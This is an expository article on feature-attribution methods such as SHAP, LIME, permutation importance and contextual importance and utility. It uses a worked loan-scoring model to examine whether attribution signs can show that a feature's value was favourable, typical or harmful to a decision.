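# Whether feature attributions can express favourable, typical or harmful contributions to a decision

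## Attribution scores and the words used to judge a feature

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model did with a particular input. A model here is any rule that takes a list of values, called features, and returns a number, called the output. The output may be a price, a risk, or the probability that a case belongs to some class. An instance is one filled-in list of features, such as the values for one house, patient or loan applicant. An attribution method gives each feature of the instance a score for its part in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents these scores as a vector φ(f, x), with one entry for each feature of the instance x under the model f.

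People usually see attribution scores in a bar chart, often with green bars for positive scores and red bars for negative ones, so it is natural to read green as good and red as bad. Researchers disagree about whether a score can show that a feature's value was good, ordinary or bad for the decision, or shows only that the value moved the output away from some point of comparison.

### A small loan model

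Consider a lender that scores its applicants with one sum:

score = 0.5 × repayment record + 0.3 × income + 0.2 × length of credit history

Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean a better record, a larger income or a longer history. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.6 or more. One applicant has the values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.49, so the lender refuses. The average applicant has 0.5 on every feature and scores 0.50. (The average applicant therefore fails too.)

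Real credit models have more features and are rarely this simple, but with a weighted sum anyone can see exactly what the model does and check an attribution against it.

### Scores without a sign

Some attribution scores have no direction by construction. The best known is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001. An analyst shuffles one feature's values among the instances to remove its information about the outcome, then measures how much worse the model's predictions become. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a version of this score as the ratio of the model's expected loss (its average error) after shuffling to its expected loss before. A ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature is shuffled, and a ratio of 1 means that the model did not rely on the feature.

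This procedure does not measure whether the feature raised or lowered anyone's output. Suppose the lender replaced "repayment record" with "missed payments", coded as 1 minus the old value, and changed the weight from 0.5 to −0.5 with a constant to match. Every applicant's score and the permutation importance would stay the same, but the feature would now lower the score instead of raising it.

Mean absolute SHAP, the other common unsigned score, averages the absolute values of a feature's signed scores over many instances (the next part explains how SHAP produces the signed scores). If the lender's applicants were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on each feature, the three averages would be 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05, in the same 5:3:2 ratio as the weights. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, tested both measures on a known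 linear function with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and both recovered the weights after rescaling. But when a model is not a weighted sum, the two measures can give different results for how much a feature matters. In the paper's model of Titanic survival, gender accounted for 48% of the total under mean absolute Shapley values and 24% under permutation importance.

A feature can have a large unsigned score without having a consistent direction. If both very low and very high body temperature raise a patient's predicted risk, temperature matters a great deal, but "temperature raises risk" is false for half of the range. *φ-Table* (2025), which proposes a way to tabulate SHAP results across a whole data set, treats magnitude and direction as different statistical objects for this reason, and shows highly ranked features whose sign is weak or unstable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness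 of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments on features extracted from inside a neural network. In those experiments, how well SHAP identified the features that mattered was separable from how well it identified their direction. This evidence is thin, since most of the associations measured did not survive correction for multiple comparisons.

### Scores with a sign

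Methods that give signed scores measure each contribution against a baseline, which can be an input, a population or a level. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, note that the baseline may vary with the goal of the attribution, and they use the most common one, the model's average output over the population. For the lender, this average is 0.50. A different baseline would give different scores, and sometimes different signs, for the same applicant and the same model.

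The Shapley value is the most studied way to divide the distance from the baseline among the features. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the joint winnings of a cooperative game among the players. When it is applied to a model, the features are the players and the output is the winnings. If the lender knows nothing about the applicant, its best guess is 0.50. As it learns the features one at a time, each one moves the expected score and gets the credit for that movement. The credit can depend on the order, so the method averages it over every possible order.

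Sarpong and Commey give a model in which the order does matter. The output is x₁ × x₂, the instance is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). If x₁ changes from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0, and x₂ is then credited with the full increase of 1. In the other order, x₁ is credited with it. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

In symbols, let N be the set of n features, and let v(S) be the expected output when the features in the subset S take the instance's values and the population supplies the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is

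φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The shares add up to 1, so the expression is a weighted average of these changes.

For a linear model the average collapses. Take f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Then v(S) contains wⱼxⱼ for every feature in S and wⱼE[Xⱼ] for every feature outside it, where E[Xⱼ] is the population mean. Adding feature i replaces wᵢE[Xᵢ] with wᵢxᵢ and leaves the other terms alone. The change is therefore the same whichever features came before, and the average of a constant is that constant:

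φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

The derivation assumes that learning the value of one feature does not change what the lender expects the others to be. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states the result for independent features. If people with long credit histories also tend to have good repayment records, and the lender updates its expectations accordingly, the scores will be different.

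Here is the refused applicant under the linear formula:

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Income | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.06 |

The three attributions add up to −0.01, which is exactly 0.49 − 0.50. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only the Shapley value combines it with two further conditions: a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. (Their formula for linear models gives the starting point as the constant w₀, which is right only if the weighted feature means add up to zero. In general it is the average output.)

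An exact calculation needs a value of v for every subset of features, 2ⁿ in all, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods for estimating Shapley values for larger models. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes the values exactly, in reasonable time, for models built from decision trees. SHAP has since become very popular, but it has determined critics. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that even exact scores can mislead about which features matter, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

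LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, produces signed scores in another way. It makes many altered copies of one instance, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation shows sneezing and headache in green, as contributions to the prediction, and the absence of fatigue in red, as evidence against it.

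On tables of numbers, LIME by default cuts each feature's range into four bins and records only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the instance. This changes what the sign means, because the weight then belongs to a statement such as "repayment record between 0.5 and 0.75", not to the repayment record itself. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, for a linear model and a large number of copies, this weight is the model's own weight multiplied by the average gap between the mean of the instance's bin and the means of the other bins.

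If the lender's applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that formula gives the refused applicant about +0.08 for repayment record and −0.10 for length of history. Income, which SHAP scored at zero, has a value of 0.5, on the edge between two bins. LIME counts it in the lower bin and scores it −0.05, but a value of 0.501 would score +0.05.

So for a linear model, the LIME score is proportional to the model's weight. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had already reached this result for a simplified version of the method in *Explaining the Explainer*, and presented it as good news. But the score and the weight have opposite signs for anyone in a low bin, because the multiplier is negative there. If the user switches off the binning, LIME's weights are close to the model's slope at the instance, and all three loan features get a positive score.

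### Three questions behind the word "positive"

The applicant's credit history has an attribution of −0.06, although its weight in the model is +0.2. Both signs are correct because the weight is how much the model's output changes as the feature's value increases, while the attribution is how much this applicant's value moves the output relative to a baseline.

The attribution shows whether a feature's present value puts the output above or below the baseline, which is the direction of contribution. A history of 0.2 is shorter than average, so it lowers the score. The weight shows whether an increase from the present value would raise or lower the output, which is the direction of effect. A longer history would raise the score. For this applicant, the directions of contribution are plus, zero and minus, while the directions of effect are all plus. In a linear model, a reader can work out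 the directions of effect from the directions of contribution by checking whether the applicant is above or below average on each feature. This check is unreliable in a model with curves and interactions.

The sign of an attribution score doesn't show its valence, which is whether a contribution counts as good or bad. The patient's sneezing has a positive score because it supports the prediction of flu, but flu is bad for the patient. Lundberg and colleagues explain a model of the risk of death, trained on 14,407 people, in which a negative score is good because it lowers the predicted risk. To judge whether a contribution is good or bad, someone has to add what is at stake and for whom. Economists would do this with a utility function, a rule that maps outcomes to how good they are for a given person or purpose.

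Published work switches between these meanings. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) expects floor area to "positively impact price", meaning that larger values should lead to higher prices, which is a direction of effect. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses "positive relevance" for features whose high values tend to occur together with high values of the target, which is an association. In one of its examples, a model uses a measured value to predict a target, and both the target and a carbohydrate-rich breakfast influence the measurement. The breakfast gets a negative score, which a reader could take for a health benefit. More likely, the score is negative because the model uses the breakfast to discount part of the measurement. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, observes that most authors also seem to use the nouns "effect", "influence", "significance" and "importance" interchangeably.

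The weight of 0.3 on income describes how the lender's formula treats a higher income, but it doesn't show whether earning more would make anyone more likely to repay. That is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey warn that answering it with most attribution methods requires assumptions that authors rarely state.

### Favourable, typical, harmful

"Favourable" means good for an outcome that someone wants. A repayment record of 0.6 is favourable for an applicant who hopes for approval, at least compared with the average.

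"Typical" means characteristic of a class, and a value can be favourable without being typical. A standard example in this literature is "Johnny D", an eight-year-old boy travelling alone on the Titanic. The model in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) gives him a 61.0% chance of survival, against an average of 40.4%. In Främling's 2023 comparison, Shapley values and LIME both gave their largest positive score to his age. According to the model, being eight was favourable for survival, but it was hardly typical of survivors, most of whom were adults.

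"Harmful" is the most ambiguous of the three words, because it has at least three meanings. A feature may lower the output, as the short credit history does. It may lower a person's welfare, which depends on what the output leads to. Or it may make the model less accurate, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the output. Fisher and colleagues point out that their ratio can fall below 1. This happens, for instance, if a model treats a feature and the outcome as rising together although one falls as the other rises, so that the model predicts more accurately with scrambled values than with real ones.

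Signed scores can also measure harm to accuracy. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) computes Shapley values for a model's predictive power instead of its output, so a negative value means that a feature makes the predictions worse. Lundberg and colleagues applied the same idea to a hospital model that predicts how long procedures will take, and used it to find the features that were degrading the model's performance over time. If a software fault at the lender began to record everyone's repayment history as perfect, that feature would raise every applicant's score while making the model less accurate. A chart of ordinary SHAP values, with the old average as the baseline, would show the feature in green because it raised the score.

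### Four positions

Researchers who work on attribution disagree about what a score can express. Some think a signed score is enough, because anyone who knows the baseline can read the direction from it. Främling argues instead that an explanation must report importance and utility separately. Importance is how much of the output's range a feature could cover, and utility is where its present value lies between the worst and the best result. Others object on mathematical grounds that even a carefully computed sign does not show how the model would respond if the feature changed. Still others hold that good and bad are not in the model at all, since they depend on whoever judges the outcome.

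## The view that a signed score already shows direction

Defenders of signed scores argue that each sign has an exact meaning, which anyone with access to the model can check. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, open with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. About 32% of passengers survived, and a simple statistical model gives this one a 67% chance. Being female raises her predicted chance of survival, while her other two values lower it, travelling third class by more and being an adult only slightly. Since everyone on board presumably wanted to survive, a reader can call the first value favourable and the other two unfavourable without any further score.

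*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) defines a feature's contribution by comparing the prediction with the one expected if the feature's value were unknown. The contribution is positive if the value increases the prediction for that instance and negative if it decreases it. In the paper's example, the model is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 and both features range evenly from −1 to 1. For the instance (½, ⅓), the contributions are +1 and −1. These cancel out, so the prediction equals the average, 4.

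The Shapley value also corrects an error in older methods, which hide one feature at a time and record the change in the result. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so those methods give both values a score of zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also hide both at once. The chance that the result is 1 is then ¾, and learning either value raises it to 1. Splitting this gain of ¼ equally gives each value a score of +⅛.

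### Why the scores add up

Local accuracy, the property that made the refused applicant's scores add up to −0.01, ties the signs to the output:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the baseline output and the other terms are the scores. Some researchers call this property efficiency or completeness. Shapley values have it because adding the features one at a time, in any order, moves the output from φ₀ to f(x), so the changes sum to f(x) − φ₀. Each score is a feature's average change over all orders, so the scores sum to the same amount.

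The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, so each score is an amount in the units of the output, such as dollars or percentage points. If an applicant's output is below the baseline, at least one feature must have a negative score, and a chart that showed every feature in green, as positive, would contain an arithmetical error.

The scores' total doesn't fix their individual signs, though. For the refused loan applicant, +0.50, 0 and −0.51 would also total −0.01. Only +0.05, 0 and −0.06 satisfy both local accuracy and the other two conditions in the uniqueness proof.

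LIME does not guarantee this. Lundberg and Lee point out that its default settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, can break local accuracy, consistency or both. In the loan example, LIME's starting value and its three scores add up to about 0.45 for the refused applicant, whose real score is 0.49. The sign of a LIME score still describes the simple model that LIME fitted, but it describes the lender's model only indirectly.

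Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people share out credit the way Shapley values do. In one task, a sickness score was 2 if a patient had both fever and cough, 5 if the patient had only one of them, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other takes away 3, so each averages +1. The answers from two such tasks, with 30 and 52 participants, agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. This is decent evidence that Shapley values match an ordinary idea of credit, but weaker evidence that people will draw the right conclusion from a score's sign. Both symptoms have positive scores in this example, yet curing either one alone would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

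### Choosing the group, choosing the question

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) use the dependence on a baseline to interpret attributions. They draw on work by psychologists who argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. They read every attribution as explaining why a model gave this output rather than the outputs of a particular group. The person who wants the explanation should choose that group deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know how it differs from the essays that got an A−. Comparing it with every essay in the pool would answer a different question.

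A proof by Merrick and Taly supports this reading. When absent features take their values from a reference group, the Shapley values for the group are the average of the Shapley values against each member separately. An attribution against "the population" is therefore an average of one-to-one comparisons.

The average of all applicants is an odd baseline for the refused applicant, since the average applicant fails too. Someone who wants to know what kept this applicant from getting a loan could compare them with the applicants who barely passed. Suppose the average values for that group are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a score of 0.61.

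| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | Attribution | Barely passed | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.03 |
| Length of credit history | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| Score | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.12 |

The repayment record has turned from favourable to unfavourable and is now the largest item against the applicant. Income was irrelevant and is now a reason for refusal. In a linear model, a sign reverses when the applicant's value lies between the two baselines, as 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

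Merrick and Taly found a similar pattern in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model predicts the risk of default, so a positive score counts against the borrower. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, which meant rejection under the cut-off they assumed. When this applicant was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the comparison was with accepted applicants, they contributed +0.02, +0.02 and +0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in both comparisons, at +0.10 and +0.11. A borrower who saw only the first set of scores would conclude that income and debt had nothing to do with the rejection.

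The sign of a feature's score depended on the comparison group in their model of who earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained a low prediction, about 0.06, for a person with a high level of education. Education scored −0.01 when they compared this person with the whole data set. They then sorted the one-to-one comparisons into five clusters. Education scored +0.08 in a cluster that held 28% of the comparisons and −0.47 in one that held 2.1%. The clustering algorithm grouped comparisons by their attributions, so it was bound to separate different patterns, and the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight. But the comparisons did contain opposite signs, which the average of −0.01 had hidden.

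### Whether the reversal is a defect

The applicant and the model are the same in the two halves of the loan table, so a critic can fairly question the value of a sign that depends on a choice made outside them. Främling makes this point with a student's average grade, which is calculated from each course's weight (its credits) and result. The calculation involves no influence until someone compares the student with a group of other students.

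Anyone free to choose the baseline can give the refused applicant almost any pattern of signs. They can set the baseline below the applicant's value on each feature they want to look good, and above it on each feature they want to look bad. A baseline of zero on every feature, a common default, gives the scores +0.30, +0.15 and +0.04, and under it no applicant to this lender could receive a negative score. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change what the attribution expresses.

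The reply is that the two sets of scores are consistent. Explaining the average applicant against those who barely passed gives scores of −0.10, −0.03 and +0.02. Adding these to the refused applicant's first set of scores (+0.05, 0, −0.06) gives the second set (−0.05, −0.03, −0.04). The second explanation therefore combines the first with an account of why the average applicant falls short. A repayment record can be better than average and still worse than the records of people who get loans.

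This reply seems right but incomplete. The reversal accurately reflects two different questions, provided the reader knows which one the chart answers. Sarpong and Commey list "Compared to what?" among the choices behind an attribution, and argue that anyone who reports the scores should also report the assumptions. A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal must also choose a comparison, whether or not its letter mentions one.

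Signs can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a deliberate question. One is sampling. SHAP usually estimates its values from a limited sample of the reference population, known as the background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that a new background sample changes the quantity that the method is estimating, so repeated runs can give different explanations for the same model and input. Merrick and Taly give a case from a model of hourly bicycle rentals. With 100 randomly chosen references, the hour of the day had a score of −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set the score was +3, and the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. Anyone who built a story on the first minus sign would have been explaining noise. (Even the +3 is misleading, because the hour was the largest single item in more than 60% of the one-to-one comparisons,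 and the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled out.)

Irrelevant references cause a different problem. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method treats all values of a feature as equally likely. Merrick and Taly tried this on the income model, where more than 90% of people have no capital gains. Nearly every artificial reference person had some, so the average prediction rose from 0.24 to 0.82, and the explained person's lack of capital gains received a score of −0.79. The arithmetic is correct, but the score explains why the prediction for this person is lower than the average for these artificial people.

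A baseline also includes a rule for filling in the features that the method treats as unknown. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) distinguishes three such rules: draw the missing values at random, draw them from cases that resemble the known values, or generate them from a causal model. The rule can determine whether a feature gets a nonzero score. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a removal firm's hiring model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores whether an applicant is good at lifting. In the firm's data, all the good lifters are men. If the method fills in missing values from similar cases, learning that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man, so lifting gets +0.05, the same as being male. If it draws them from the whole population, lifting gets 0 and being male gets +0.10. When the values come from similar cases, a plus sign means that knowing the fact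 raises the expected output, not that the model used the fact. An auditor looking for discrimination could easily miss the difference.

How much the choice of reference data matters in practice is disputed. *RelShap* (2026) holds that the effect is negligible as long as the reference data has the same distribution as the training data, and that the danger lies in references that are heavily skewed or have been manipulated. This is consistent with the loan example. Two fair samples of all applicants represent the same population, so they should give the same signs, apart from sampling error. Switching to applicants who barely passed deliberately changes the distribution, so the signs should change.

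### The same feature under the opposite class

A sign also depends on which output someone chose to explain. In a model with two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Explaining the other class therefore reverses the sign of every Shapley value but keeps its size. Štrumbelj and Kononenko remark that they could have explained "survival = no" for their Titanic passenger. The baseline would then be 68% and the prediction 33%, being female would have a negative value, and a third-class ticket would have a positive one. In 2013 they named the chosen class the "point-of-view class".

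This reversal is harmless if the chart names the class, but it can mislead readers when the colours suggest merit. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their examples, a model that sorts messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". They use green for words that support the first and magenta for words that support the second. The colours show which class a word supports and give readers no reason to think either class is better.

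When a model chooses among three or more classes, no class has a single opposite, and "why this class?" can have a different answer from "why this class rather than that one?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adapts methods for explaining image classifiers to the second question by applying them to the score of class A minus the score of class B. Suppose a grey coat has a Shapley value of +0.10 for "wolf" and +0.15 for "husky". The coat supports "wolf" considered alone, but it counts against the model's choice of "wolf" over "husky", because its value for that comparison is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05.

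### Comparing an instance with one peer

If an average is too abstract a baseline, a method can use a single real case instead. *From Abstract to Actionable* proposes Pairwise Shapley Values, which explain an instance by comparing it with one chosen peer. The approach is modelled on how estate agents value a home, starting from the sale price of a similar one and adjusting for the differences. When the method treats a feature as absent, it inserts the peer's value for that feature.

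In the paper's house-price examples, one conventional SHAP chart assigns −$97,000 to a house's floor area of 1,360 square feet. Another, which fills in missing values differently, assigns −$316,000 to the same feature of the same house. Neither chart shows what size of house it uses as the reference. The pairwise chart shows that a home has 430 square feet less than its comparable, which lowers the predicted price by $27,000, and that its traffic noise is two levels lower, which raises the price by $38,000.

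By construction, a feature on which the two cases agree always gets zero, and swapping the cases reverses every sign. If size makes the house worth $27,000 less than its peer, it makes the peer worth $27,000 more than the house.

The researchers then tested whether the signs match what people expect. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on home sales in King County, Washington, from January 2020 to October 2023, and explained its predictions for sales in December 2023. They expected larger floor area and a higher grade to raise the price, and more traffic noise to lower it. For each pair of homes, they divided the attribution by the difference in the feature's value to get a figure such as dollars per square foot. For the conventional methods, which don't work in pairs, they divided the difference between the two homes' attributions instead. A pair counted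 as a match if this figure had the expected sign, or if the feature had the same value in both homes and the attribution was zero.

The pairwise methods had the highest match rates on all three features. The paper plots these rates but doesn't give percentages in the text, though its statistics for floor area give an idea of the gap. The average was $189 per square foot with a standard deviation of $139 when comparable homes were the peers, and $172 with a standard deviation of $239 under a standard SHAP method, so the SHAP values spread much further across zero.

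The result is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the rule for ties favours the pairwise methods, which always assign zero to equal values, while the others often don't. That could matter a lot for a feature with few levels, such as traffic noise. Second, the test measures whether explanations match human expectations about the direction of a feature's effect on price. If the random forest had learned something strange about traffic noise, a faithful explanation should show an unexpected sign, and it would score lower as a result. The paper proposes using the match rate to check whether a model behaves sensibly, but that only works if one already trusts the explanations.

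It is also unclear how much the choice of peer contributed. Match rates generally rose as the two homes became more alike, which supports choosing peers carefully. Yet randomly chosen peers gave almost the same average for floor area, $190.50 per square foot. The paper reports no significant differences among its three ways of choosing peers, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for random peers against each of the other two. The differences are probably real but too small to matter for floor area.

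The choice can matter a great deal for an individual. One approved applicant to the small lender has the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and scores 0.65. Another has 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 and scores 0.61. When the refused applicant is compared with the first, the repayment record contributes −0.10 and income contributes nothing. When the comparison is with the second, the repayment record contributes +0.05 and income −0.09. Whether the repayment record appears to be a problem therefore depends on which peer is used. Merrick and Taly's approach would keep both comparisons and show how widely they vary. The pairwise method shows only one, which is easier to read, but according to the paper some unusual cases may have no suitable peer.

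## The view that importance and utility must be reported separately

Kary Främling, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, objects that a signed score combines how much a feature matters to the output and how good its current value is in one number. A score of zero could belong to a feature that the model ignores, or to a decisive feature with a middling value. He reports the two facts separately, as Contextual Importance (CI) and Contextual Utility (CU), and calls the method CIU.

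### Choosing a waste site

The method grew out of a planning problem, which Främling (2020) recounts in *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI*. In the early 1990s the French region of Rhône-Alpes was looking for a place to dispose of industrial waste, with more than 3,000 possible sites and 15 criteria, from geology to cost. The dozens of people who had a say disagreed about how much each criterion should count and about questions such as when the effect on recreation became too big. The project tried a rule-based expert system and two established ranking methods, and the decision makers chose between them partly by how well the results of each could be explained.

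One of the ranking methods was essentially a weighted sum. In multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with options that have several attributes, the sum looks like this:

u(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each utility function uᵢ turns the value of one attribute into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Each weight wᵢ is the attribute's importance and uᵢ(xᵢ) is the utility of its value, so anyone can explain a choice by listing the heavily weighted attributes and how well the option does on each.

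The weights and utility functions were matters of opinion, and Främling hoped that a neural network could learn them from data on existing sites. But a trained network has no explicit wᵢ or uᵢ, so he substituted CI and CU, which he first presented in a 1992 thesis. Främling and Graillot presented the approach at a neural-network conference in 1995, in *Extracting Explanations from Neural Networks*, but by his account the audience saw little use in it. Most researchers were then trying to turn whole networks into rules. Främling dropped the subject after his doctorate in 1996 and returned to it about two decades later, when interest in explanation revived.

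### What a single number hides

Främling's example of the student's average grade shows what gets lost. A course's importance is its share of the credits, and its utility is the student's result as a fraction of full marks. Suppose a thesis carries 40% of the credits and a seminar 10%. The student gets 60% for the thesis and 90% for the seminar, and the group's average is 50% in both. The influence of each course is its weight times the distance from the group:

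thesis: 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.04

seminar: 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.04

A chart would show the thesis and the seminar as two equal green bars, even though full marks for the thesis would raise the student's average by 0.16 and full marks for the seminar by only 0.01. Many combinations of weight and result give an influence of 0.04, so a reader can't work out the weight and the result from the influence alone. Främling states this as a general difference between the methods, in that an influence can be calculated from CI and CU, but not the reverse.

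This is true when only the score is known. Someone who also knows the student's result and the group's average can divide the score, 0.04, by the difference between them, 0.1, to recover the thesis's weight. But this only works for a weighted sum, and it fails when the student's result equals the average, because both numbers are then zero.

### The formulas

For a feature i, let yminᵢ and ymaxᵢ be the lowest and highest outputs that the model gives when feature i varies and everything else about the instance stays fixed. Let MIN and MAX be the limits of the output as a whole, and y the output for the instance. Then

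CI = (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ) / (MAX − MIN)

CU = (y − yminᵢ) / (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ)

Contextual importance (CI) is the share of the output's range that the feature can cover. Contextual utility (CU) is how far up that part of the range the current output sits. Both run from 0 to 1. Främling calls them contextual because they can change when the other features change. For example, the outdoor temperature matters a great deal to someone's comfort when they are outside but hardly at all when they are inside.

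The formula for CU assumes that a higher output is better. For a house buyer who wants a low price, CU is instead measured downwards from ymaxᵢ.

A signed score can be built from the two numbers. Främling's 2024 paper on py-ciu, his Python package for the method, defines it as

contextual influence = CI × (CU − CU_ref)

where CU_ref is a reference level, by default 0.5. (His 2022 paper also multiplies by the width of the scale, so on a scale from −1 to 1 every influence is twice as large.)

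The only hard part is finding yminᵢ and ymaxᵢ. For a feature with categories, py-ciu tries every category. For a numerical feature, it tries the lowest and highest permitted values, then adds random values between them until it has 100 samples by default. It also includes the instance itself, runs the model on all of these and keeps the smallest and largest outputs. The result is exact if the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases. If the output peaks in the middle, a random value has to land near the peak, or CI comes out too small.

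### The refused applicant again

The small lender's score runs from 0 to 1. If the refused applicant's repayment record varies from 0 to 1 while income stays at 0.5 and history at 0.2, the score goes from 0.19 to 0.69. CI is therefore 0.5, and CU is (0.49 − 0.19) / 0.50 = 0.6. The same steps for the other features give the following:

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score | CI | CU | Influence | Room for improvement |
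|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.05 | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Length of credit history | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

CI equals the lender's weights and CU equals the applicant's values, as expected for a weighted sum in which each feature runs from 0 to 1. With a reference of 0.5, the influence column matches the Shapley values because the average applicant also has 0.5 on every feature. If the average income were 0.7, the Shapley value for income would be −0.06, but the contextual influence would still be zero.

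Främling considers the fixed reference an advantage because 0.5 means "averagely good" regardless of the data. Patil and Främling (2023) add in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* that other reference levels suit other tasks. In intrusion detection, for example, a reference of 0 makes sense because each sign of a threat can only increase suspicion.

With the applicants who barely passed as the reference, the influences again match the Shapley values, and the repayment record's influence becomes negative. So contextual influence depends on a baseline just as SHAP does, but the CI and CU columns stay the same whichever group is the reference. The reference can also be another case. In the py-ciu paper, Främling compares two houses to explain why one has a predicted price of $740,222 and the other $568,000. The more expensive house's basement scores about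 14% better, though he concedes that readers might wonder what 14% means for a basement.

The last column of the table is CI × (1 − CU), the amount that the best possible value of the feature would add to the score, as a share of the whole range. It contradicts the influence column in two places. The repayment record has the only positive influence, yet the applicant has most to gain from improving it. Income has an influence of zero, yet it could add 0.15. The applicant needs 0.11 more to pass and could get it by raising just one feature: income from 0.5 to 0.87, the repayment record to 0.82, or the length of history to 0.75.

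py-ciu draws this as a "potential influence" plot. A pale bar has the length of CI, and a solid bar covers the fraction of it given by CU. The part left pale is the room for improvement, and the solid part is how much a worse value could cost.

Främling warns that the plot is only a guide to which changes are worth trying. It doesn't show which changes are possible or how hard they would be, and changing one feature may change the CI and CU of the others. In his own example of Johnny D, an eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, sex has a CI of 0.27 and a CU of 0, so by this measure it has the greatest room for improvement, even though he can't change it.

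Some users of the method have dropped CU. *Black Box Model Explanations and the Human Interpretability Expectations* (2022), a study of models that predict homicides, kept only CI because the two measures ranked the features identically in preliminary tests. Identical rankings are a weak reason to discard CU. CI and CU also rank the loan features identically, but CI alone would not show that history has more room for improvement than income. The study also describes CU as a measure of how much the model uses an attribute, which is closer to importance than to what Främling means by utility.

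### When every score is zero

If an instance resembles the baseline, all of its influence scores are close to zero. Främling calls this a null explanation. The average applicant to the small lender, who is also refused, gets Shapley values of 0, 0 and 0. These correctly add up to the applicant's difference from the average, which is zero, but they don't help the applicant understand the refusal.

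CI is still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for this applicant, and CU is 0.5 for all three features. The room for improvement is 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so it makes sense to start with the repayment record, which has the most.

A defender of SHAP would reply that this is the wrong baseline for explaining why the lender refused. A comparison with the applicants who barely passed shows where the average applicant falls short, mostly on the repayment record. Främling has no good answer to this for refused applicants as a group, because a sensible baseline always leaves a gap between a refused applicant's score and a passing one.

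A zero for a single feature is harder to explain away. If the applicant's income matched the average of those who barely passed, its score would be zero against that baseline too. A feature that the lender's formula doesn't use, such as shoe size, would also score zero. CI distinguishes the two features because it is 0.3 for income and 0 for shoe size.

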